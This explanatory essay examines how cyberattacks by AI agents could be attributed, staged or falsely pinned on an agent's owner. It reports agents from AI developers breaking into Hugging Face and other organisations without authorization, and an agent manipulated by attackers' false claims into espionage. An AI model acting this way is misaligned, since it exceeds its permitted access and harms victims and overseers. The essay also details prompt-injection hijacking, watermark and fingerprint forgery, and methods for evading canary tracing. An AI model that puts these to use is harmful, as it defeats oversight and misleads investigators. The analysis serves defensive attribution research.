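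In June, Binance noticed that one of the two colleagues had downloaded a tampered program, so it replaced the computer and changed the credentials. This cut the hackers off, but they had already learned what this engineer did and who else was on the team, and in October they came back and stole new credentials. Transfers then went on for nearly four hours, partly because Binance had to devise new procedures for withdrawing the permissions the hackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, but the damage from an attack on a power grid could not be frozen in this way.

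The AI tool may have played only a small part. Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that all the other steps were conventional and that "none of it required a model". It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the hackers gave the tool instructions or only used its access. If they only used its access, the case is closer to credential theft than to the hijacking of an agent.

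The theft was not a false flag, since Binance both owned the tool and was the victim. Although the thieves used Binance's own tool, the FBI announced two days after the theft that North Korea was responsible, in a statement quoted in Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The US Secret Service agreed, and both agencies named a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, according to Greig (2026), *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denies responsibility.

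A staged attack would be harder to investigate than the Binance theft. Binance held the tool's records and had good reason to share them, whereas an accused government might refuse to share its logs. Thieves also have to move the money somewhere they can spend it. The FBI published a list of the addresses where the Binance hackers kept theirs and watched them convert it into another currency. An instigator that only wants to cause damage would leave no stolen money to trace.

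### Locks on bombs and locks on models

A government that loses a nuclear weapon may still be able to stop the thief from using it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, where allied troops or intruders might have seized one. The locks prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions lock the thief out after a few wrong guesses, and guards can also disable some weapons themselves.

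Such a lock works well because a weapon is a single object. The thief has only one to experiment on and may ruin it by tampering. The owner can also count its weapons and notice that one is missing, although this is not foolproof. In August 2007, it took the US Air Force about a day and a half to notice that crews had loaded six nuclear warheads onto a bomber by mistake.

Parts of an agent can have similar locks. The owner can revoke the agent's credentials and switch off the machines running its copies. The owner can also configure the most dangerous tools to work only after a person approves each action, which is probably the closest equivalent to a launch code. These locks work because the owner, or somebody the owner can call, still controls what they protect.

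An owner can encrypt a model's weights, and a thief who takes the encrypted file without the key cannot use it. But the weights have to be decrypted for the model to run. Some processors keep the decrypted weights inside protected hardware, which makes them harder to copy at that stage. Once somebody copies them in usable form, the owner cannot disable or recall the copy. A limit on wrong password guesses does not help, because the thief can keep a spare copy. The thief can also try to train away a password or refusal that was trained into the model, since it exists only as a pattern in the weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory check will not reveal the theft.

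The evidence on how well developers protect their weights consists mostly of stated aims. A 2024 RAND study listed 38 ways to steal weights and set out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its protections by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights and requiring a second person to approve access to them. It aimed these measures mainly at non-state attackers and did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated state operations. This is a serious gap here because an intelligence service is the most likely instigator.

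An owner can shut off captured machines and credentials if it notices in time, but it cannot revoke stolen model weights. In a staged attack, however, the weights usually implicate the owner much less than the machines and credentials do. The exception is a secret model known to belong to one government, because its weights would implicate that government.

### The chance of losing at least one copy

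Most figures on hijacking come from tests. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published results for an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of attempts, and the best new attack, developed by the testers against that model, succeeded in 81%. In a public contest the same year, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Newer models are harder to hijack, but repeated attempts still improve an attacker's chances. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that in one test a single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, while at least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time.

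These percentages measure how often attempts to hijack an agent succeed. The share of agents in everyday use that have been captured is much harder to establish, because companies may not notice a capture or may keep quiet about it. Segal called the Binance theft the first large incident in which the misuse of a company's own AI tools had appeared in the public record.

Even a small risk per copy adds up across many copies. If each copy has a probability *p* of being captured in a given period, and the captures are independent, the chance that an instigator captures at least one of *n* copies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, that chance is about 18% with 200 copies, 63% with 1,000, and 95% with 3,000, which is roughly the number the owner runs in the invented case of the blacked-out capital.

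Captures are unlikely to be independent, however, because copies share a model, instructions and often keys. In the extreme case, one flaw exposes either all the copies or none. The chance of losing at least one copy is then 0.1%, whether there are 200 or 3,000, but an instigator who finds the flaw gets all of them. The average number captured is still one per thousand copies, the same as if captures were independent. Independent captures would often give instigators a single copy, which might be enough to implicate the owner but not to do serious harm. A shared flaw would rarely give them any copies, but when it did, they could have enough for a large attack.

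An instigator also needs a copy that can do something useful. If only 50 of 1,000 copies can reach systems outside the owner's network, the chance of losing at least one of those 50 is about 5%, again assuming each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of being captured. The risk may be higher, because an instigator can capture a less useful copy and use it to reach a better one, as the Binance hackers used one engineer's computer to reach two colleagues with access to the wallets.

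## Impersonating an agent without holding it

An instigator that cannot capture any of the owner's agents can still make its own attack look like the work of one. It does not have to enter the owner's systems, so it cannot set off the owner's alarms. It can also attack anything its own tools can reach. But it has to fake or copy all the evidence that points to the owner.

Some of this evidence is easy to fake. An attacker can choose the file timestamps, the language settings and the name an agent gives when it contacts a server, and can rent a server in the owner's country to get a plausible network address. But nobody can practically forge a cryptographic signature without the private key, and an instigator that steals the key has captured part of the agent.

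The instigator can also copy how the owner's agents work, including which tools they tend to use and how they search a network. Security companies already publish descriptions of these habits for well-known hacking groups. The instigator can put such a description in an agent's instructions, whereas human hackers would have to practise another group's habits. If the owner uses a public model, the instigator can also run the same one, and some of the resemblance is then genuine.

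The easiest method is a false claim of responsibility. In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted messages on its website in the name of the "CyberCaliphate", supposedly a branch of Islamic State. French investigators soon suspected Russian hackers, and in 2018 the British government listed CyberCaliphate among the names used by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. A false claim is most believable when it names a group that wants credit. A government planning a deniable attack would not sign it, so a message in its name would look suspicious, although one from supposed patriotic volunteers in its country might not.

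### The same model in many hands

Investigators may be able to tell which model an attacking agent runs on. Models' writing contains unintended patterns, and *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes how a classifier can use them to match a text to the model that wrote it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a classifier that correctly identified which of five models wrote 97% of chat responses, and a tool called LLMmap that distinguished 42 model versions by asking each one eight questions.

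Because a victim can't put eight questions to an agent that is attacking it, *Say Shibboleth* (2026) proposes setting traps. The bait is a set of deploy keys, credentials for releasing software. To reach them, the agent has to name its model, write some text, and wait on a call that the trap holds open. The trap can also give clues about the agent's harness, the program that connects the model to its tools and decides, for example, when to cut off a slow command. When the researchers told agents to hide what they were, the model names the agents gave became less reliable, but their wording still helped identify the model.

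Closely related models are harder to tell apart. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) tested pairs from the same family, where guessing would be right half the time. One method was right 92% of the time for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, but only 62% of the time for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. Such results also depend, according to the survey, on the system prompt and on the settings that control how the model picks its words, and the attacker chooses both.

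Even if investigators know for certain which model an attack used, this only narrows the suspects to everyone who can use that model. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that the agent's owner is responsible, or odds of 1 to 4, and then find that the attack used the model the owner always uses. If half the other suspects would also have used it, the finding doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. If only one in a hundred would have, the odds rise to 25 to 1, or 96%.

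That calculation assumes the other suspects chose their models without considering the owner. An instigator that wants to frame the owner will deliberately pick the owner's model. The finding is then equally likely whether the owner or the instigator attacked, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

The harness may be more useful evidence of who ran the agent. An instigator can download the owner's harness if it is a popular public one, but may not know how it behaves if the owner wrote it. A mismatch could then help to clear the owner, but only if the victim knows how the real harness behaves, and a government is unlikely to have told its rivals.

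### Olympic Destroyer

The best-documented attempt to frame a country for a cyberattack predates AI agents. On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program later named Olympic Destroyer spread through the Games' computers. It shut down display monitors, disabled the Wi-Fi and took the Olympics website offline, according to ITWeb's *Cybersecurity firm analyses Olympic Games malware* (2018). Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reports that it also hit two ski resort hotels, a firm whose software automates parts of ski resorts, and the French IT company Atos.

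Several clues pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group that works for North Korea. *The devil's in the Rich header*, an analysis on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes them. The program destroyed files by overwriting them with zeroes in 4,096-byte blocks, as did malware from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus. This was weak evidence, because the Bluenoroff malware also renamed each file before deleting it.

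The stronger clue was in the Rich header, a short record that Microsoft's programming tools insert near the start of most Windows programs. Researchers have worked out that this record, which Microsoft has never documented, lists the tools that built the program, their versions, and how many components each produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiper was identical to one in a Bluenoroff sample. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky's researchers as saying this discovery "brought a big shock".

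Other companies found different leads. SecurityWeek reported that Intezer, which looks for reused code, found links to China, and that Kaspersky also found signs of APT28, a group working for the GRU. On 14 February Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that such a mixture of similarities might be a false flag meant to confuse researchers.

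Kaspersky's accounts differ on how convincing the North Korean clue was. *The Olympic False Flag* says that the company's researchers tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible. They reconsidered after visiting an affected site in South Korea, where the attackers' methods and apparent motive did not fit Lazarus. North Korea had sent athletes to the Games, and Kim Jong Un's sister attended the opening ceremony. On the company's blog, however, the researchers recall that the match they found on 13 February seemed too good to be true from the start.

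Igor Soumenkov, a Kaspersky researcher, noticed that the header did not match the rest of the wiper. It listed the tools of Visual Studio 6, a version of Microsoft's programming software from 1998. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it had start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. Somebody had copied the header from the Bluenoroff file into the wiper.

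They then found another copy of the wiper, which someone in France had uploaded to a virus-scanning website on the day of the attack. Its timestamp showed that the attackers had built it at 10:42 GMT, less than two hours after the attack on the hotels. They had removed a 60-minute delay before the computers shut down. This copy also had a genuine header, and Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

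Kaspersky published its findings on 8 March, 27 days after the attack, showing that the evidence against Lazarus was forged. SBS reported that Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk was sure that the attackers had planted the North Korean fingerprint but did not know who they were.

Governments attributed the attack to Russia. In late February the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence officials blamed the GRU, and in October 2020 the United States charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, also known as Sandworm or APT44. Russia denied involvement, but it had a plausible motive because the International Olympic Committee had barred its athletes from competing under the Russian flag after a doping scandal.

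Any forger risks leaving a clue so obvious that it looks planted or so obscure that nobody notices it. The GRU chose the Rich header, which few people knew about, so it was counting on an expert to find the clue and trust it. The clue nearly fooled some of the researchers, but no government is known to have retaliated against North Korea. South Korea was also under no pressure to strike back within hours.

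### One model, five hacking groups

AI agents may make it much easier to copy a group's behaviour. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, play five hacking groups: Russia's APT28, APT29 and Sandworm, China's APT41, and Lazarus. Each agent's instructions came from its group's page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. The Sandworm agent's instructions mentioned the false flags in Olympic Destroyer.

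The agents attacked two simulated networks. One had about 20 machines and belonged to a fictional technology company. The other was a military exercise with about 15 machines, representing a hospital and a government agency. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare each network, and the attack then ran for about five and a half hours. Each of the five groups attacked each network twice, once with Opus 4.6 defending and once with a much smaller model, for a total of 20 runs.

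All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and the agents took full control of 2 to 12 machines. Balassone and colleagues count all ten attacks on the military network as defended or stalemated, although in one of them the attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended. The results differed because the military network was divided into closed-off segments, while on the company network the agents could use passwords preset on its equipment.

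In the successful runs, 80% of the techniques the agents used when imitating APT29 appeared in that group's public profile. The share was 71% for APT28, 64% for APT41, 60% for Sandworm and 55% for Lazarus. Balassone and colleagues conclude that anybody with access to a capable model could pass for a known hacking group, which would make false flags "trivially accessible".

The results do not support so strong a conclusion. The percentages measure how much of an agent's activity matched the profile. The agents used only 4% to 34% of the techniques in the profile that were possible on these networks. Whichever of the five groups they played, the agents failed to break in through targeted phishing emails, write their own malware, encrypt their communications with the machines they controlled, or cover their tracks. Investigators pay close attention to custom malware in particular, and the GRU's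 forgers faked details of it.

Balassone and colleagues also scored the agents against the same pages they had used to write the agents' instructions, which included example commands for a group's signature techniques. A high score shows that an agent did what it was told, but not that its attack looked more like that group's than any other's, because many techniques are common to all hackers. The study had no agent without an assigned group for comparison, and it scored each run only against the group the agent was imitating.

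The paper's own data suggest that the groups were hard to tell apart. All 20 runs began with the same scanning and password guessing, and in 8 of the 10 successful ones the agent took over Velociraptor, the defenders' security tool, to control other machines. Balassone and colleagues name three later techniques that distinguished the groups, but each was also used by a second group. APT28 logged in with stolen password hashes (as did Lazarus), APT29 posed as one of the network's central servers to obtain such hashes (as did Sandworm), and APT41 tampered with a login component to collect passwords (as did APT28).

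Balassone and colleagues seem inconsistent about how well their agents imitated real groups. In the abstract, they write that the imitations were good enough for people to mistake them for the real groups. In the discussion, they write that the agents' behaviour bore little resemblance to the assigned profiles, and that defenders could not tell the groups apart because the imitation was "too generic". The data fit the second description better. The difference matters to an instigator because a good imitation could get a particular owner blamed, while a generic attack only hides who was behind it.

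Nobody asked an analyst to name the culprit, although that would have been the most direct test of whether the imitations could deceive. In a better experiment, researchers would mix records of real and imitated intrusions, hide their origins, and ask experienced investigators whom they would blame and how confident they were. They would also let the investigators examine the malware and servers, since investigators rarely rely on a list of techniques alone.

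The paper acknowledges other limits. It used one attacking model, one harness and five of more than 140 catalogued groups, although an early trial with a different harness gave similar results for APT28 and APT29. Opus 4.6 drafted the reports from which the researchers identified the techniques, and a person then checked them against the logs. Several authors work for Alias Robotics, a security company that developed both the harness and the smaller defending model, so they have a commercial interest in AI attacks seeming formidable. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

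### Forged watermarks

Some developers watermark their models' output so that they can recognise it later. A common method for text uses a secret key and the preceding tokens (words or parts of words) to divide the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. A reader sees nothing unusual, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

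Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, give the usual test. If a text has *T* tokens, of which *g* are green, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, the detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

and reports a watermark if *z* is above 4. With 400 tokens and γ at 25%, an unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens, and the detector would need at least 135.

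A forger can imitate a model's watermark without the key by collecting marked text from the model and learning which words the watermark favours. *DITTO* (An, Park et al., 2025) trains a small model on the marked text and compares its word probabilities before and after training. The consistent changes are mostly due to the watermark, and the method adds them to another model's probabilities as that model writes. The detector then attributes the forged text to the original model.

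Later methods need less material. In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 100 pairs of texts, each an unmarked passage and a watermarked paraphrase of it. Across six watermarking schemes and five forging models, between 29% and 62% of the forgeries passed the detector while keeping the original meaning. When Huang and colleagues tried DITTO on the same schemes, its success rate ranged from almost zero to 56%.

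How often watermark forgery succeeds depends on the method and on how good the text has to be. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested two forgery methods on one family of watermarks. With one, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forgeries, but only 47% to 64% were also of acceptable quality. With the other, the detector accepted at most 1%.

Forged watermarks can leave traces. A forger has learned the green words only for combinations it has seen, so it imitates the watermark better in common phrases than in rare ones, while the real key works equally well for both. Gloaguen and colleagues built a test based on this difference. With 3,000 tokens, the test caught more than 90% of forgeries while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine texts. With 500 tokens, it caught only 16% to 62%, depending on the settings. The test cannot work if the forger has stolen the key, and a forger that knows about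 the test might learn to avoid the pattern.

An attacker can also take text with a real watermark and change a few important words, which often leaves the watermark intact. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining a watermark that survives editing with one that breaks easily. If only the durable one remains, somebody has probably altered the text. *DualGuard* (2025) also uses two signals, but describes a harder problem in which a model may write harmful text itself after a prompt injection. Text from a hijacked agent would therefore carry a genuine watermark, and testing for forgery would not clear the agent's owner.

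Watermarks probably matter less in a network intrusion than in a fake document. An agent breaking into a power company mostly issues commands, which usually have only a few correct forms and so leave little room for a watermark. The victim would also need a detector, and the owner or the model's developer normally holds the key. The risk is greater with watermarks that encode a customer's identity. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that a forger could use one to incriminate a particular user.

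### Forged fingerprints

A fingerprint is harder to replace than a watermark because it comes from the model's ordinary habits. But Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) show in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that one model can learn to pass for another. They address a different fraud, in which a company charges for an expensive model and secretly runs a cheap one. Their method, GhostPrint, collects the expensive model's answers to the kinds of questions an inspector would ask and trains the cheap model to give similar answers.

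They tried it against three identity tests. LLMmap sends questions designed to reveal a model's identity, a style classifier analyzes ordinary answers, and a statistical test compares a batch of answers with a reference batch. The table shows how often the cheap model passed as the expensive one before and after training.

| Cheap model posing as expensive model | LLMmap | Style classifier | Statistical test |
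|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 59% | 7% → 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% | 7% → 71% | 33% → 40% |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6% → 80% | 29% → 64% | 43% → 60% |
| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% → 0% | 1% → 95% | 0% → 33% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 0% → 6% | 1% → 97% | 0% → 7% |

Fooling one test is much easier than fooling all three. Zhang and colleagues also trained models from the first three rows to pass every test. If the test results were independent, those models would pass all three only about 8% to 21% of the time. The experiments also favoured the forger, who knew how each test worked and what sort of questions to expect, and who only had to imitate models that were small by current standards.

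Zhang and colleagues prove that a small adjustment to a weaker model cannot reproduce a stronger one on every possible input, but it can exactly match the few features of the answers that a simple enough test checks. Investigators therefore benefit from using more varied tests and keeping some of them secret. *iSeal* (2025) similarly makes proof of a model's ownership depend on a secret stored outside the model, because some existing fingerprints let anyone who can query a model extract its features and falsely claim to own it.

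An instigator does not need GhostPrint if the owner uses a public model, because the instigator can run the same model. It would need a forgery only if the owner's model were secret, but GhostPrint requires a supply of the target model's answers, which an outsider would have trouble getting. The victim would also need some of the secret model's answers before it could recognise the imitation.

### Where forgeries fail

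The GRU's hackers knew about the Rich header but either did not know or did not care that the rest of the file would contradict it. A forger has to make all the evidence consistent, including details it has never thought about, because one mistake may be enough for an investigator. An AI agent could help the forger by comparing a program with its header before release, and it would be less likely than a hurried person to leave the fake header out of a later copy. But it could not check the forgery against facts it lacks about the owner, such as how a private harness behaves or what the owner's unpublished malware looks like.

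Attackers also leave traces outside the files they forge. In *Sandworm* (2019), the journalist Andy Greenberg recounts how Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security firm FireEye, set aside the confusing code of Olympic Destroyer, which hackers had disguised as a North Korean program, and examined the infected documents they had emailed to their targets. By tracing the servers behind these documents, he found a web address that Russian hackers had used against American election officials in 2016.

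Evidence from outside the attacked network is even harder to fake, because the instigator cannot plant it there. Dutch newspapers and broadcasters reported in January 2018 that the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into APT29's network in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera. A victim with similar access to the instigator's network might see it prepare the attack. Access to the owner's network is less useful, because finding no order does not prove that nobody gave one. A spy agency also has to be inside the right network before the attack, and it is more likely to have spent years getting into a main rival's systems than into those of a small state or private group that had never seemed dangerous.

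## Tracing an attack from the agent to whoever ordered it

To find out who ordered an attack by an AI agent, investigators have to trace it from the machine that sent the traffic to the model that chose the commands, then to the account using the model, the account's owner, and finally the order itself. The victim can do only part of this tracing without help.

A victim can start tracing an attack from the commands, files and network addresses it left on the victim's systems. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. They worked out how the attacker had got in and which credentials it had touched, and they thought its harness came from security research. But they could not tell which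 model it was running on. They thought it might be a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* that it was neither, and that the models were OpenAI's own.

Once inside, the agent relied mostly on exposed service credentials, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Logs record actions taken with such a credential under the name of the service it belongs to, so an intruder can look like one of the victim's own programs.

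Only the provider, the company that runs the model for its customers, has records linking the model to an account, so investigators need its help. To identify the account's owner, they rely on what the provider knows about the customer, such as payment details and login IP addresses. A customer can give a false name, use a stolen card or buy access through a reseller, so the account may lead only to a front company.

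Technical evidence cannot show whether an agent's owner ordered the attack. Investigators would need a written instruction, a recorded approval, an intercepted conversation or a witness, and nearly all of that is inside the owner's government. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that tracing an attack to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

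If an instigator has impersonated the agent, investigators who get far enough should find a break in the trail, such as a session under an account the owner never had. If the instigator has captured the agent, they will find no break before the last step, because the machine, the model and the account really are the owner's. In the invented blackout, better forensic work would therefore only have made the investigators more confident that the owner was responsible.

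### Four explanations

A victim that has traced an attack to what looks like the owner's agent has four explanations to weigh.

| Explanation | Evidence that would set it apart | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The owner ordered the attack | An official's instruction or approval | The owner; the provider, if there is one; spies with access to either |
| An instigator captured the agent | Planted text in what the agent read, altered instructions, or a key in use while the agent was idle | The owner; the provider; network operators that saw the instigator connect |
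| An instigator impersonated the agent | No matching activity in the owner's complete logs, a session under another account, or contradictions in the forged evidence | The owner; the provider; the victim |
| The agent acted unbidden | An innocent task, and a record of how the agent got from it to the attack without outside instructions | The owner; the provider |

The owner has evidence on all four. Unless the victim has well-placed spies, it has little evidence on any of them except impersonation, so it has to rely on the owner, the party it suspects, for the rest.

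Even an investigator who could read the whole log might be unable to tell whether the agent's owner ordered the attack or an intruder had captured the agent. If the malicious instruction arrived in a web page, the log should show where it came from. If an intruder rewrote the agent's standing instructions, the log may show only a change made with a valid password, just as it would if an official had made the change. A guilty owner could also stage a hijacking by posting the instruction on a web page and sending its agent to read it. Even a complete, unaltered log could then mislead investigators into blaming an outsider.

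When an order is vague, it is hard to tell whether an agent was following it or acting on its own. For example, a ministry might tell an agent to find out how a rival's power grid could fail, and the agent might test its answer on the real grid and cause a blackout. The ministry did not order the blackout, but most victims would still blame it.

Two explanations can also be partly true at once. Governments break into each other's infrastructure in peacetime in case they need the access later. American agencies reported in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. If an instigator captures an agent that its owner was already using for such work, the victim will find months of hostile preparation ordered by the owner, followed by an attack ordered by the instigator.

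The fourth explanation, that the agent acted without orders, was until recently the least familiar. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) lists several cases from a single summer. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the website of the US Department of Education, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. Investigators now have several examples of agents attacking without orders, but none on record of agents being captured to frame their owners. That is a reason to take the fourth explanation seriously when an attack looks pointless, but a weaker one when the attack hits a rival's power grid during a dispute.

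### Searching a provider's logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a method for tracing an agent's behaviour to the account behind it. An investigating authority plants a distinctive signal, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read. The authority notes when the agent reads it, then asks each model provider to search the sessions active around that time. The signal should be in the provider's logs, because the agent has to pass what it reads to the model. The search gives the provider a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. The provider can then suspend an account or give the details to the authority.

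The simplest canary is an exact string, such as an invented reference number. In tests where the operator made no attempt to hide, the search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a server's responses. An operator trying to hide can use a filter to rewrite everything the agent reads before it reaches the model. This defeats exact strings, but it can also make the agent worse at its work. The hacking agent in the tests solved 46% of its tasks without a filter, 27% with one that removed anything resembling a tracking code, and 9% with one designed to remove canaries.

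To trace operators that hide, Chocron and colleagues use canaries based on meaning instead of wording. On a web page, the canary might be the page's purpose, layout and style. Each of these properties is common on its own, so the authority secretly picks several from a longer list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain enough of them.

They tested this on conversations, web pages and hacking tasks. The conversations came from a set of 200,000 written by a small Qwen model, and the web pages came from a public archive. In the hacking tasks, an agent running on another small Qwen model had to find hidden text on 15 practice websites by exploiting their weaknesses. In the main comparison, each marked session contained five signals, and the provider needed to find three of them in a conversation or four in the other two settings. The table gives the share of marked sessions that the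 search found when the operator did nothing, rephrased everything, or knew the full list of possible signals and rewrote any it recognised. The last column gives the share of unmarked sessions flagged by mistake.

| Setting | No evasion | Rephrasing | Targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
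| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting works well in conversations because each signal appears in only one message, whereas a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. In hacking tasks, it also hurts the attacker by reducing the share of tasks the agent solves, from 39% to 17% in runs with six signals and from 31% to 9% in separate runs with seven. An operator could instead drop every session that seems to contain too many signals, but this would also discard unmarked sessions, because ordinary material often has the same properties. The strictest rule tested for hacking tasks would have discarded 43% of unmarked sessions.

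False matches matter more here than they would in a fraud case. If 10,000 sessions were active in the search window, a rate of 1.5% would produce 150 innocent suspects, and a rate of 10.6% would produce 1,060. A stricter setting, which placed nine signals in a conversation and required the provider to find six, cut the rate to 0.2%, or 20 sessions in 10,000, but the search then missed a fifth of the marked sessions. The provider's staff could read those 20 sessions and discard any unrelated to the attack. The estimates for hacking tasks are rough because they rest on only 150 unmarked sessions. In hacking tasks and on web pages, the marked sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

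A surprise attack might end before anyone could plant a signal. However, any sufficiently long string that the agent read also counts as an exact canary if it appears nowhere else in the search window. A blacked-out power company could therefore give providers a list of file names from the computers the agent went through, along with the time. This should work if the attacker did not filter what its agent read.

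If an instigator had hijacked the owner's agent, the search would correctly find the owner's account, but it could also produce the evidence that clears the owner. When the agent runs on somebody else's service, the provider's log contains the full text that went into the model, including any planted instruction, and neither the owner nor the instigator can easily delete it. The victim has to trust the provider, though. Chocron and colleagues assume the provider is honest, but a government might not trust a company based in the country it suspects.

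### When the provider is the one that notices

The best-documented investigation of this kind began with the provider, Anthropic, which in mid-September 2025 noticed the espionage campaign that hackers were running through Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company spent ten days mapping the operation, while banning accounts as it found them, notifying organisations under attack and working with the authorities. The hackers broke into a handful of their targets.

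The records showed that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the important steps, including the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Approvals like these are good evidence that an agent did not act on its own, but because a hijacker who controlled the account could also give them, they are not evidence against capture.

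The records also contained the hackers' false claims to Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. An investigator who believed this would have concluded that the attacks were authorised.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publish the evidence that linked the accounts to the Chinese state. It also acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude. Outsiders must therefore do their own intelligence work or trust the company on the last two steps, from the accounts to a group and from the group to a government. Such investigations have since become routine. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, lists 37 group designations under a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026.

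This route fails when the attacker runs the model on private machines, because no outside provider has an account or a log to search. Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their method and accept that an attacker can escape it by giving up hosted models. They expect most attackers to keep using them, because commercial services offer the strongest models and are the easiest to use. Intelligence services are a likely exception, because they have the money for their own hardware and good reason to hide their operations from a foreign company. Doing without hosted models is also less of a disadvantage than it was. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, after the safeguards on commercial models had blocked the work.

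Investigators would then have to trace the machine directly to its owner, with the methods they use against human hackers. Those methods have worked against Turla and the GRU, but they took weeks at best and sometimes years. They usually identified a hacking group or the service that ran it, but seldom uncovered the order to attack.

### What signatures and attestation prove

Another group of proposals would give each agent an identity that it can prove, in most cases with digital signatures. The agent keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. When it signs a message with the private key, anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. This check cannot show whether the agent was following its owner's wishes, because a hijacked agent signs in the same way.

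Signed delegation adds a record of permission. The owner signs a statement that a particular agent may do certain things until a set date, and the agent presents it with each request. If an agent with permission to scan its own government's networks tries to log in to a foreign power station, a system that checks the statement will refuse. But the power station's computers have no reason to ask an intruder for the statement, and an agent that gets in through a security hole never has to present one.

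Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, combine these ideas in a framework with four layers:

- The algorithmic fingerprint ties the identity to one particular model. It includes a hash, a short number calculated from the model, which changes if anybody alters the model.
- The behavioural fingerprint records how the agent performs over time, so that a sudden change can raise suspicion.
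- The cryptographic identity is a decentralised identifier, which the agent's controller creates from a public key without needing a central registrar.
- The delegation layer binds the agent's actions to a responsible person, within limits of time and scope.

The layers are good at exposing a swapped model. In an example that Ramil and colleagues use to criticise an earlier proposal, an attacker replaces an agent's model and persuades a trusted certifier to approve the new one. The certificate is valid, but the agent's behaviour no longer matches its record. The framework also makes it hard for an outsider without the private key to impersonate a registered agent.

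Prompt injection would get past most of these checks, because the weights and their hash stay the same and the agent still has its own key and a valid delegation. Only the behavioural layer might detect the attack, and a single short attack may not change an agent's record much, particularly if the agent normally probes networks. Ramil and colleagues also exclude stolen employee credentials from their threat model, leaving them to other defences. This is a large exclusion for anyone worried about captured agents, since the hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 used credentials stolen from an employee.

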